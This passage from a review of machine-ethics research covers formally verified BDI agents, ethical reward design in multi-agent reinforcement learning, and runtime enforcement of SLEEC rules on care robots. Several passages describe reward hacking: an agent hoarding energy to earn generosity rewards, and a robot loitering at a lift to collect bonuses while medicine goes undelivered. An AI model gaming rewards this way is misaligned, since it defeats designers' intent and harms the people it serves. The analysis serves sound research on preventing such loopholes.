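These conditions let a prover handle each part of the tree separately. GDT4MAS automatically generates proof obligations, logical statements that the prover must establish. Some state that a plan achieves its goal, others that the agent makes the progress its designer requires, and others that the agent preserves its invariants, the properties that must stay true throughout. The translated ethical properties become part of these invariants, so the prover must show that the agent never violates them.

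### A proof about a lie

In the case study used in both papers, three agents, A, B and C, are looking for a meeting date. A proposes one, and C has to refuse and give the others a reason. Of C's four possible reasons, the first and third would hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B. C's moral rules are to hurt nobody and to tell the truth, and its ethical rule puts not hurting people first.

Both moral rules always apply, so the second of the three properties has no effect. The other two require C to choose a reason that doesn't hurt the listener, and to give the true one if it is harmless. Mermet and Simon list the permitted answers to A, and the same formulas give those to B:

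| C's true reason | C may tell A | C may tell B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. C has a date with A's wife | 2 or 4 | 1 |
| 2. C is ill | 2 | 2 |
| 3. A is bad at organising meetings | 2 or 4 | 3 |
| 4. C had an accident in the car that B lent him | 4 | 1, 2 or 3 |

Suppose C's program always told A that C was ill. It would pass for the first three reasons but fail for the fourth, because the accident doesn't hurt A, so C must mention it. The prover couldn't prove that the program preserves the invariant, and the designer would have to change the program.

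Mermet and Simon derive the properties that C must satisfy, but they give no goal tree for C and don't report running a prover on it. Their case study shows how to turn conflicting moral rules into consistent properties, but not how difficult the proofs would be for a realistic agent.

The answers to B also show how oddly a provably correct agent could behave, because the formal rule depends only on whether an answer hurts the person who hears it. If C is seeing A's wife, it must tell B, and nothing stops B from telling A. If C has damaged B's car, it is allowed to tell B falsely that it is seeing A's wife.

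A designer can't easily repair this by requiring C to give both agents the same reason, because the method so far handles only rules that restrict each variable separately, and this rule would link two variables. Mermet and Simon mention the same problem for a car that should slow down on ice according to how sharply it turns.

GDT4MAS uses first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects of a kind but is only semi-decidable. If a prover fails to find a proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the prover. Splitting the proof into small obligations is meant to make the second case rare.

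### Checking every choice an aircraft can make

A model checker examines all the possible executions of a system instead of constructing a proof by deduction. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used one to verify a BDI agent that controls an uncrewed aircraft. They wrote the agent in Ethan, a programming language they had designed for the purpose.

The agent's ordinary plans follow the rules of the air, and the researchers assume that these plans are ethical. If no plan applies, or one has failed, the agent requests alternatives from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If plans tie, it chooses the one with the fewest violations at that level of seriousness.

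In one scenario the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on the runway:

| Route | What the aircraft risks, with the rank of each concern |
|---|---|
| Left | Damaging itself (1), hitting the runway lights (2) |
| Right | Damaging itself (1), hitting a member of staff (3) |
| Straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, report that they could verify that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". They used the checker to test whether the agent ever violates a concern when a more ethical plan is available, not whether a particular action, such as turning left, is right.

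Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar check on a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. The robot ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which the researchers used only as a test code of ethics. Under each law, either task in a pair could be better, or the two could be equal. Three tasks make three pairs, which gives up to 27 combinations per law. The checker searched the combinations and confirmed, for instance, that the robot violated the third law only if every other task violated the first or second.

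Many model checkers examine a simplified model, which may differ from the real program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* explains that AJPF, the tool used in this research, instead examines the executions of the program itself. A GDT4MAS proof applies to a specification, so a designer can find mistakes before anyone writes the code, but then needs further proofs to show that the code matches the specification.

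Large systems are a problem for model checking, as the cupboard example showed. Mermet and Simon add that model checkers often can't handle statements about all objects of a kind. They also criticise *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), in which a robot picks the safest action, because ethics affects the robot's behaviour only when it uses that procedure. The same is largely true of Ethan, whose ordinary plans are assumed to be ethical. In GDT4MAS, by contrast, an invariant applies to everything the agent does.

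### Values that a decision uses up

Boissier and colleagues also model ethical decisions with Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. Each token represents a value, and a decision that goes against a value uses up its token. They simulate the possible decisions and compare which values remain after each, but they don't prove anything about a program.

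In the model of the diabetes monitor, the patient has eaten sweets, and the three values are the patient's autonomy, the patient's health, and honesty. Doing nothing betrays health and honesty. Warning only the patient betrays autonomy and honesty, since the physician doesn't find out. Telling only the physician betrays no value, so it looks best.

Boissier and colleagues then ask whether the agent has lied by omission to the patient, who doesn't know about the report. If honesty covers the patient too, telling the physician betrays one value, and it would betray two if the designer also added privacy, as many as either alternative. The simulation helps expose such questions, but its result depends on which values the designer puts into the diagram. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) also uses Petri nets for formal verification, in models that make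 ethical decisions by assessing risk.

### When the program is right and the rule is wrong

A proof shows that a program obeys a formal rule, but not that the rule is good or that the sensors are accurate.

Dennis and Fisher illustrate the first problem with a fire at night in a smart home. The house could turn on the lights, tell people to leave, or do both. The designers gave the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. They expected the house to do both, for a total of 9. But the program followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a bad means to a good end, and the house did not evacuate anyone.

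The program had applied the doctrine correctly. The researchers who built it couldn't agree on how to fix the example, although Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Electricity use would then be a side effect, which the doctrine allows.

They conclude that designers need to check both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that the theory gives acceptable results in particular scenarios. The second check includes testing whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. For the uncrewed aircraft, they checked an emergency landing with every combination of four possible sites, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

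A code listing in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* shows why the second kind of check matters. It ranks the four concerns in the brake scenario backwards, with 4 for damage to the aircraft itself and 1 for hitting a manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those numbers would go straight on and hit the other aircraft. This is presumably a slip in the listing, since the paper reports that the agent turned left. A check of the scenario would reveal the mistake, but a check that the agent always follows its ranking would succeed whether the ranking was correct or backwards.

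The second problem is that the agent can act only on its beliefs. In the brake scenario, it relies on the planner's labels, which the researchers wrote by hand. If the planner overlooked the member of staff, the agent would turn right, believing that this risked only the aircraft itself, and the verified property would still hold. Likewise, a care robot may be proven to call the nurse whenever it believes the woman has fallen, but it won't call if she is behind the bed, where its camera can't see her.

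Defenders of formal methods can reply that people can at least inspect a written rule and dispute it. For example, an airport could object that the ranking treats hitting a manned aircraft as worse than hitting a person on foot. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating the verified properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with what they wanted. But the smart home's rules also looked straightforward, and its designers missed what followed from them. People need to see how a rule works in difficult cases before they approve it.

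### Agents that learn

Formal verification needs an explicit description of how the agent decides, and an agent that has learned its ethics from examples may not have one. Dennis and Fisher think that formal verification of purely learned ethics may be beyond current methods, and suggest less formal checks such as testing. If the agent learns explicit rules or rankings, designers can verify those formally.

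Designers can also keep machine learning out of the final decision. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends leaving executive decisions to symbolic components such as BDI agents, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still follows that advice. The 2026 paper's proofs are about the BDI program. If such a program were combined with a neural network for recognising falls, the proofs would cover what the robot does after the network reports a fall, but not whether the network detects a fall when one happens.

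If an agent keeps learning from its user, an earlier proof may no longer hold. Dennis and Fisher propose that the agent recheck its ethics against standard scenarios as it learns, and raise an alert if the user's preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. For example, if the care robot learned to put the woman's privacy first, it would check the case in which she is lying on the floor, and warn somebody if it would no longer call the nurse.

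## Learning agents rewarded for ethical conduct

A program that learns by trial and error may contain no written rule for a prover to check, but its designer can still influence what it learns by choosing its rewards. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward over time. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, point out that nobody tells such an agent which action was correct. The designer therefore has to express an ethical rule as numerical rewards.

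One way to set the ethical reward is to compare the agent with people. Wu and Lin added a term to the task reward that depends on how far the agent's behaviour differs from an average person's. Chaput and colleagues object that people also drive too fast and act out of spite, so someone would have to inspect the data on human behaviour first. Other researchers write the ethical reward themselves and work out how much weight it needs.

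### Several learners in one place

A Markov game is the usual model of several agents learning together. It lists the possible states, each agent's actions in each state, the probability of each possible next state given what all the agents do, and the reward each agent receives. An agent's policy specifies what it does in each state. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts about a tenth as much as one now.

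A single agent only has to find the policy with the highest value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that single-agent learning therefore avoids the normative questions that dominate the multi-agent case. With several agents, the best policy for one usually depends on the others' policies, so researchers look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. In a dominant equilibrium, each agent's policy is best for it whatever the others do, so it can learn that policy without predicting their behavior.

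### What yielding has to be worth

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, give every agent an individual reward for its own task and an ethical reward. The ethical reward consists of penalties for breaking moral requirements and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. The designer combines the two:

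total reward = individual reward + *w* × ethical reward.

Ethical embedding means finding a weight *w* that makes ethical conduct an equilibrium. The researchers want the smallest weight that works, because agents may neglect their own tasks if it is too large. The method extends a single-agent version from *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot reaches a lift at the same time as a stretcher. It gains 10 by taking the lift at once and 7 by yielding, and yielding also earns an ethical reward of 2. The robot prefers to yield when

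7 + 2*w* > 10, so *w* > 1.5.

A second robot carries hot meals and gains only 6 if it yields, so it needs a weight above 2. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the same weight for all agents because they think it unfair to reward some more than others for the same good conduct. A weight of 2.1 would be enough for both robots. If the designer doubled the ethical reward for yielding to 4, the required weights would halve and the robots would behave as before. The researchers prove that this holds for whole games, so the designer needn't worry about the scale of the ethical rewards.

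In a full game, the method first computes each agent's best-ethical policy, which is the one that does best at the agent's own task among those that collect the most bonuses and the fewest penalties. For each agent, it then finds the smallest weight that makes the agent follow this policy when all the other agents follow theirs. It takes the largest of these weights.

### What the guarantee assumes

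Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that some weight on the ethical reward makes ethical conduct a dominant equilibrium if each agent has a best-ethical policy that remains best whatever the others do. The proof also assumes that the game is finite, that all agents get the same ethical reward for the same action, and that no action earns both a bonus and a penalty.

The theorem's main assumption is hard to meet. If lifting a patient takes two robots and the bonus comes only when she is up, neither robot gains anything by trying alone, so each robot's best policy depends on what the other does. The theorem also doesn't cover dilemmas in which no ethical policy exists. For example, a robot that can reach a fallen patient only by entering a forbidden room can't both collect the bonus for helping and avoid the penalty for entering.

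The procedure for calculating the weight also requires that any weight that makes ethical conduct worthwhile when everyone else behaves ethically still does so when they don't. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where a few agents can do all that is needed, as when one passer-by pulls a drowning child out of a pond. They have no general test for whether a game meets the main assumption and leave one to future work.

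They also take the ethical rewards as given. A malicious designer could use the same method to teach bad conduct, so they recommend that an ethics expert oversee any real application.

### Apples and a donation box

They tested the method on a version of the gathering game, in which two agents collect apples on a grid of twelve cells. Apples grow in three of the cells, and each agent needs ten to survive. Agent 2 is more efficient and gets the apple whenever both agents step on the same cell. The agents can also put apples into a donation box or take them out.

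An agent loses 1 point per step while it has fewer than ten apples, gains 1 for gathering an apple and loses 1 for donating one. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room, and −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough. The researchers trained the agents for 60,000 episodes with each of three box sizes, and once without any ethical reward. They then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version:

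| Box capacity | Weight | Agent 1's apples | Agent 2's apples | Apples left in box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

(The Gini ratio is 0 if both agents have the same number of apples and 1 if one has them all.)

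Agent 2 learned to secure its own ten apples and then donate, while Agent 1 learned to take from the box until it had enough. The total number of apples was between 41 and 44 in every version, so the ethical reward mainly changed who got them. Even the smallest box was enough to save Agent 1. With the largest, more than a third of the apples ended up in the box when neither agent needed them, because the reward was for donating, regardless of need.

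The researchers also tried agents that keep the two rewards separate and give one strict priority over the other. When these agents put ethics first, both survived, but Agent 2 ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When they put their own task first, they didn't use the box and Agent 1 died. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue that a designer can't count on agents to choose the right order, and should build the incentive into the environment instead. This is easy in a simulation, but in a hospital the robot's maker would have to agree to train it on the hospital's rewards.

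The agents in this experiment could see the whole grid, and their simplified model of it had 18,432 states. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) used a 16 × 32 map with five agents, each of which saw only a 9 × 9 area. The agents were trained with deep learning, which can handle far more states but isn't certain to find an equilibrium, so the guarantee no longer held.

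Their method approximates the weight by trial. They first trained the agents with a weight of 10, to see what ethical conduct looks like, and then with a weight of 0. For Agent 5, the two resulting policies have equal total value when

−164.65 + 15.33*w* = −125.33 − 0.28*w*,

which gives a weight of about 2.5. No other agent needed more, so they added a small margin and trained again at 2.6. All five agents then survived in every simulation, compared with none of the simulations at a weight of 0. They committed no unethical actions in 1,000 simulations of 500 steps. This is good evidence that the method can work without its guarantee, at least in this game. Nearly all the donations came from the two efficient agents, which did somewhat worse at their own task than before.

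### Judges in an energy grid

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use one moral value, whose reward the designer writes as a formula. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* uses several values and replaces the formula with judges from a simplified version of ETHICAA, partly because a lawyer or resident may find explicit moral rules easier to understand than a formula.

In a simulated neighbourhood, 20 households, five offices and a school share energy. At each step, every building's agent decides how much to consume, store, give away and buy from the national network. Four judges score its action, one each for security of supply, affordability, inclusiveness and environmental sustainability. One of the sustainability judge's rules treats buying up to 100 watts as supporting the grid's autonomy and buying more as going against it.

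In the logic-based version, a judge rates each part of an action as moral, immoral or neutral. The judge's score is the number of moral ratings divided by the total number of moral and immoral ratings. Suppose one judge rates the three parts of an action moral, neutral and neutral, which gives 1/1 = 1. Another rates them immoral, immoral and moral, which gives 1/3. The learning agent receives the average, 2/3.

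Designers can switch judges on or off during training to simulate a change in society's values. In one test, the agents started with only the affordability judge and got another judge every 2,000 steps. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* reports that the agents adapted when the rules changed. When each logic-based judge worked alone, agents scored close to 1 on affordability and security of supply but only about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Results did not differ significantly in a neighbourhood of 101 buildings.

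Agents scored above 0.9 in every setting when the judges weighed arguments. The score is the average reward, so it shows that the agents learned to satisfy the judges. Whether they treated their neighbours well depends on how good the judges' rules are.

### Earning the reward without the conduct

*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives an example in which reward does not match ethical conduct. An agent hoards energy at one step so that it can give energy away at the next and be rewarded for generosity. A judge that weighs arguments can handle this with an extra argument, "the agent hoarded energy before", which defeats the argument that it gave energy. Somebody still has to notice the pattern and write the new argument, but a designer who sees rewards alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 can look up which arguments applied at each step.

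The way a judge counts arguments can create a loophole too. One of the formulas tested with these judges is

min(1, (1 + arguments for) ÷ (1 + arguments against)).

An action with no arguments on either side scores 1, so an agent could get full marks by doing nothing that any argument mentions.

The delivery robot could exploit its bonus in a similar way. At a weight of 2.1, it loses 3 by yielding and earns 4.2. If it can wait near the lift and yield to more stretchers for the same loss, it gains a net 1.2 each time while the medicine stays undelivered. Ethical embedding wouldn't prevent this, because it defines an ethical policy as one that collects as many bonuses as possible. A penalty would work better. If the robot loses 2 times the weight for taking the lift ahead of a stretcher and gains nothing for yielding, it still yields once the weight exceeds 1.5, but it has no reason to look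 for stretchers.

Bonuses are safer when a penalty discourages agents from undoing a rewarded act in order to repeat it. In the gathering game, an agent with eleven apples could donate one, take it back and donate it again. Each round would earn an ethical reward of 0.7 without a penalty for taking, but the penalty of 1 turns this into a loss of 0.3.

### Values without an exchange rate

A weight works like an exchange rate between an agent's task and its ethics, and many people would deny that such a rate exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues can reply that their weight is high enough that no individual gain in the game outweighs the ethical reward, so ethics always comes first within the model. But always putting the ethical reward first can also be wrong. If the robot is delivering an antidote and taking the lift at once is worth 100, the method raises the weight above 46.5 and the robot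 still yields. The patient's need for the antidote should have been part of the ethical reward.

Weights have another limit when there are several moral values. Suppose a care robot can follow one of three policies, with these scores:

| Policy | Privacy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the camera | 10 | 0 |
| Always use the camera | 0 | 10 |
| Use it only if the patient doesn't answer | 4 | 4 |

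Most families would probably choose the third policy, but no pair of weights selects it. With equal weights it scores 8 against 10 for each of the others, and unequal weights favour one of the extremes even more. Ethical embedding avoids this problem because it always aims to maximise a single ethical reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave multiple values to future work.

The energy-grid researchers also tried using the lowest score from any judge as the reward. This would select the third policy, whose lowest score is 4. However, if faulty rules keep one judge's score at 0.2, the agent gets no reward for improving its other scores. They therefore tried picking one judge's score at random, with low scores more likely to be picked. If the scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the lowest is picked 75% of the time. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* describes later work in which the learning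 agents instead identify conflicts between values and settle them according to human preferences.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) keeps the rewards separate during learning. In its weaker kind of equilibrium, no agent can improve on all its objectives at once by changing only its own policy. All three camera policies meet this condition, so somebody still has to choose between them. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) relies less on numbers. When an agent violates an obligation, a "moral judge", who can be a person, tells it which obligation it violated and why. The agent then applies that reason whenever the same morally relevant facts hold. This avoids setting an exchange rate between rewards, but the judge must be able to recognise the violation and explain it.

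### When another agent joins

Suppose the hospital buys a third robot to carry blood samples, which gains 10 by taking the lift at once and 4 by yielding. At the existing weight of 2.1, yielding is worth only 8.2, so the new robot won't yield. If the extra traffic also reduces the meal robot's gain from yielding from 6 to 5, yielding is worth only 9.2 to that robot, and it stops yielding too. A dominant equilibrium holds whatever the existing agents do, but adding an agent changes the game. The designer would have to calculate a new weight and retrain the robots. In the two-agent gathering game, calculating the weight took about an hour and training took 24 hours.

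If the newcomer's maker won't use the hospital's rewards, the robot might learn the local norms by watching. Behaviour that goes against an agent's own interest is useful evidence of a norm. Suppose the robot starts by assigning a 50% probability to a norm of yielding, and expects robots to yield 90% of the time with the norm and 10% without it. After seeing one robot yield, it should raise the probability of the norm to 90%, and after seeing a second, to almost 99%.

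Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, apply this kind of inference to medicine. They note that earlier methods can lead agents to adopt "silly" norms, so they have their agents also test a suspected norm in a simulated health care environment. They report that the agents learned two clinical protocols and formed no strong belief in any of 30 control norms. This is encouraging, but picking two protocols from a prepared list is much easier than working out a hospital's unwritten rules.

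Their agents also learn what doctors usually do, rather than what they should do. Li and colleagues used records from a neurological centre for 2016 to 2020, and report that in small groups each agent's estimate of the common practice came very close to the actual practice. They describe this practice as the current best, but their model defines it as a weighted mixture of what the groups of agents tend to do. The result therefore supports only the claim that agents can learn what is customary, which could include bad habits, such as hospital robots pushing in ahead of stretchers.

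## Enforcing rules on a care robot while it works

A hospital that can't retrain a robot, or doesn't trust what the robot has learned, can run a second program alongside it that monitors the situation and intervenes when a rule applies. Researchers call this runtime enforcement and the second program an enforcer. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for a care robot. It applies SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in a restricted form of English that people without technical training can read.

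### A rule with two exceptions

A SLEEC rule requires a response when an event occurs, sometimes within a time limit. It may have exceptions, introduced by "unless", which cancel the response or replace it with another. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. When a patient tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless she is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless she is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

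| The patient asks, and she is | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed and calm | Keeps them closed and explains why |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens the curtains |

The exception for distress takes precedence because it comes last. Whoever wrote it presumably thought that a refusal would harm a distressed patient more than being seen would.

In SLEEC@run.time, an exception counts only if every exception before it also holds. If C₀ is the condition that triggers the rule, C₁, C₂ and so on are the exceptions, and Oᵢ is the response that goes with Cᵢ, the robot must do Oᵢ when

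C₀ to Cᵢ are all true and Cᵢ₊₁ is false.

This makes no difference to the curtains, but it does affect the rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for mealtimes. It applies when a patient isn't ready to eat:

| The patient is | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Awake | Reminds her to eat |
| Asleep, but not in REM sleep | Gently wakes her, and alerts the nurse if this fails within five minutes |
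| In REM sleep | Lets her sleep and informs the nurse |
| In REM sleep and at risk of hypoglycaemia | Alerts the nurse |

A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) therefore gets only a reminder to eat. A nurse reading the rule would probably expect that risk to override everything else. Discussing a similar rule about exercise, De Sanctis and colleagues say that severe physical problems should be handled in the robot's ordinary program, outside the SLEEC rules. That separation is reasonable, but the nurse would need to know about it.

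### Who writes the rules

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) want ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users to write the rules together. The group starts with a principle, such as autonomy, and looks for something concrete to stand in for it, such as the user's assent. It then links this to something the robot can detect, such as a spoken yes, and writes a rule about it. If the robot can't detect what the rule needs, the developers have to add that ability or the group has to change the rule. If neither works, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome.

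Their example is ALMI, a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

Fewer kinds of people helped write the rules for SLEEC@run.time. De Sanctis and colleagues drafted them, then interviewed four computer science academics who had all published on SLEEC. The academics disagreed about a rule against sharing medical data without the patient's consent. Two thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers agreed with another, who thought it merely stated a legal requirement. Input from a lawyer and some patients would have been useful.

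### Finding faulty rules before the robot starts work

People with different expertise can easily write rules that clash. Two of the rules for ALMI were:

- When the smoke detector goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Suppose a woman falls and refuses help, and the smoke detector goes off a minute later. One rule requires the robot to call for help by the third minute, but another forbids it to call until the fourth. The toolkit SLEEC-TK finds such conflicts by translating the rules into a formal model and checking them in pairs. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to one minute. This removes the conflict, but the robot then has to respect the woman's refusal for only a minute. An exception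 for fire would interfere less with her wishes.

Some rules conflict in every situation. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must open the curtains within 30 minutes under one rule and must not open them within 40 minutes under another. A rule can also be redundant because others already imply it. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would add nothing to the two-minute rule.

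A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, examines all the rules together, so it can also detect when they are too strict or too lax. For ALMI, it found that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, who can't assent. Under the revised rule, the robot respects a refusal only if the person is responsive, so it needs a new way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply.

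LEGOS-SLEEC can't find a danger that nobody has described, so it can find this problem only if someone specifies what the robot must still be able to do. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that people should resolve conflicts first, because the check for rules that are too strict or too lax leaves out situations in which rules conflict. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) reports a preliminary study of the tool with eight stakeholders, which is enough people to collect suggestions but too few to show that the tool leads to better rules.

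### How the enforcer controls the robot

De Sanctis and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, who must follow a strict diet and an exercise program. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends. Nine rules cover training, meals, and requests for food or medical data.

Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she can't eat yet, unless her glucose is low, in which case it gives her a snack that her diet allows and informs the nurse. Suppose she asks at four in the afternoon, when her glucose is low. The enforcer then goes through a loop of four steps:

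1. **Monitoring.** It collects data from the robot and the watch and converts them into the conditions that the rules use, such as "low glucose". Similarly, a temperature of 26 °C or more becomes "the room is too warm".
2. **Analysis.** It runs a formal model of the rules on these conditions and finds that the food rule applies, along with its exception.
3. **Planning.** The model returns the robot's obligations, which are to give her the snack and inform the nurse.
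4. **Execution.** The enforcer translates the obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot, which carries them out ahead of anything else it had planned.

The model is an abstract state machine, which consists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, make these changes". The computer evaluates all the rules together at each step. Designers can simulate the model beforehand and add constraints, such as forbidding the enforcer to order the robot to open and close the door at the same time. Because the model is separate from the robot's program, staff can replace the rules while the robot is working.

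The enforcer reacts to conditions rather than checking each action the robot proposes. If an unauthorised visitor asks for a patient's medical data, the request triggers a rule, and the enforcer orders the robot to refuse and explain why, even if the robot had planned to answer. But if the robot's own program made it send the data to a visitor who hadn't asked, none of the nine rules would apply, so the enforcer would not step in.

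Calinescu and colleagues describe "guardrails" that also constrain the robot's own decisions, for example by blocking an emergency call that a conscious person has refused. A care home would probably want both, since a robot can do harm by acting or by failing to act.

### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases with random conditions and worked out which obligations the rules implied in each. The enforcer returned the expected obligations in all 750. A small Turtlebot 4 robot simulated the sensor readings and the care robot's actions, while the enforcer ran on a workstation connected to it by Wi-Fi.

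| Time taken | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Average, from a change in conditions to the robot's receipt of an obligation | 76.1 |
| Shortest and longest | 63 and 104 |
| Average for running the formal model alone | 1.68 |

They also tested 110 artificial sets of rules, with 50 cases for each. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (default responses and exceptions). This is unlikely to matter for one robot, because the nine rules have 23 clauses in total and models with around 300 clauses still ran in less than 300 milliseconds.

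The 76-millisecond delay ends when the robot receives the obligation, before it acts. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to reach a stable state before it changes what it is doing, and a robot that is helping someone out of a chair may take much longer than 76 milliseconds to reach one. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, one design for ALMI gave priority to finishing the current task. A check of that design found a case in which a person fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot called for help after the four-minute limit.

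Neither the 750 tests nor a formal proof can show that the rules themselves are good. For example, one rule is supposed to make the robot ask whether it may leave the door open when a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm. As printed, the rule's last exception makes the robot do nothing if it has not asked for permission, so it would never ask. The researchers presumably meant "if it has already asked".

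The researchers also tried the system on ARI, a real humanoid robot, using the rule about exercise. ARI chose the right response to the conditions, but this prototype did not yet handle time limits. The researchers report no trial with patients, so nobody knows how often the sensors would misjudge whether someone is distressed or asleep. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which supplied the logic behind SLEEC@run.time, warns that the whole system still needs an ethical review.

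### One enforcer for all the robots, or one each

De Sanctis and colleagues designed their enforcer for a single robot. Other researchers have studied enforcement in groups of agents, but not with SLEEC rules, so applying their results to a care home is partly guesswork.

Suppose the rehabilitation centre buys a second robot with its own enforcer and the same nine rules. A patient with low glucose asks both robots for food. Each enforcer correctly has its robot give her a snack, and she eats both. She gets too much even though both robots follow the rules, as with the double dose from the medicine cupboard.

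A single enforcer for both robots could order just one snack. Speed wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since even ten robots, each with its own copy of the rules, would need only 230 clauses. But the enforcer would need data from every robot, and if it failed, none would have rules to follow.

Rules about combinations of actions are harder for a central enforcer. Four robots with ten possible actions each have 10,000 combinations. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) studied "shields", which are enforcers that block unsafe actions by learning agents, and found a central shield infeasible in examples with four agents. It instead used several shields, each covering part of the environment. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a later version in which each agent has its own shield, and shields merge when agents come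 close together. That would suit a hospital, where robots on different floors rarely need to coordinate.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows with a simple example that separate enforcers can be too cautious. In a version of that example set in the elderly woman's home, the dispenser and the care robot can each give her the evening dose or wait, and the only danger is that both give it. A central shield would allow the other three combinations. But if each device has its own shield and may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must always wait and she never gets her tablets.

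Adalat and colleagues solve this with promises that the designers verify in advance. If the robot promises never to give the evening dose, the dispenser can safely give it. The devices don't need a central controller while they work. But if the dispenser jams, the robot's promise prevents it from giving the dose instead, unless the designers included an exception that both devices can detect.

Enforcers can also agree on corrections while the system runs. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) describes enforcers that each observe and change only their own component and pass possible corrections from one to the next. One version considers every combination and picks the correction that changes the fewest facts, but the number of combinations can double with every fact in the rule. Another version needs less computation because each enforcer passes on only its own best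 option.

One example is a crossroads where exactly two opposite traffic lights must be green. Suppose lights 1, 2 and 4 are green, and lights 2 and 4 face each other. Turning light 1 red would be enough to satisfy the rule. In the version that needs less computation, the enforcer for light 1 goes first and leaves it green, because the other lights can still change to satisfy the rule. Lights 2 and 4 then have to turn red, and light 3 has to turn green.

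Making the fewest changes is a questionable standard for care. If the dispenser and the robot both start to give the woman a dose, cancelling either one counts as a single change, so the method chooses between them arbitrarily. The family might prefer the robot to give the dose, because it can also check that she swallows the tablets.

### When enforcers disagree about what happened

Gallay and Falcone assume that every message arrives unaltered and that no enforcer gives false information. Neither assumption is safe in a home. If the dispenser gives the woman her tablets but its message to the robot's enforcer gets lost, the enforcer has the same information as if the dispenser had given her nothing.

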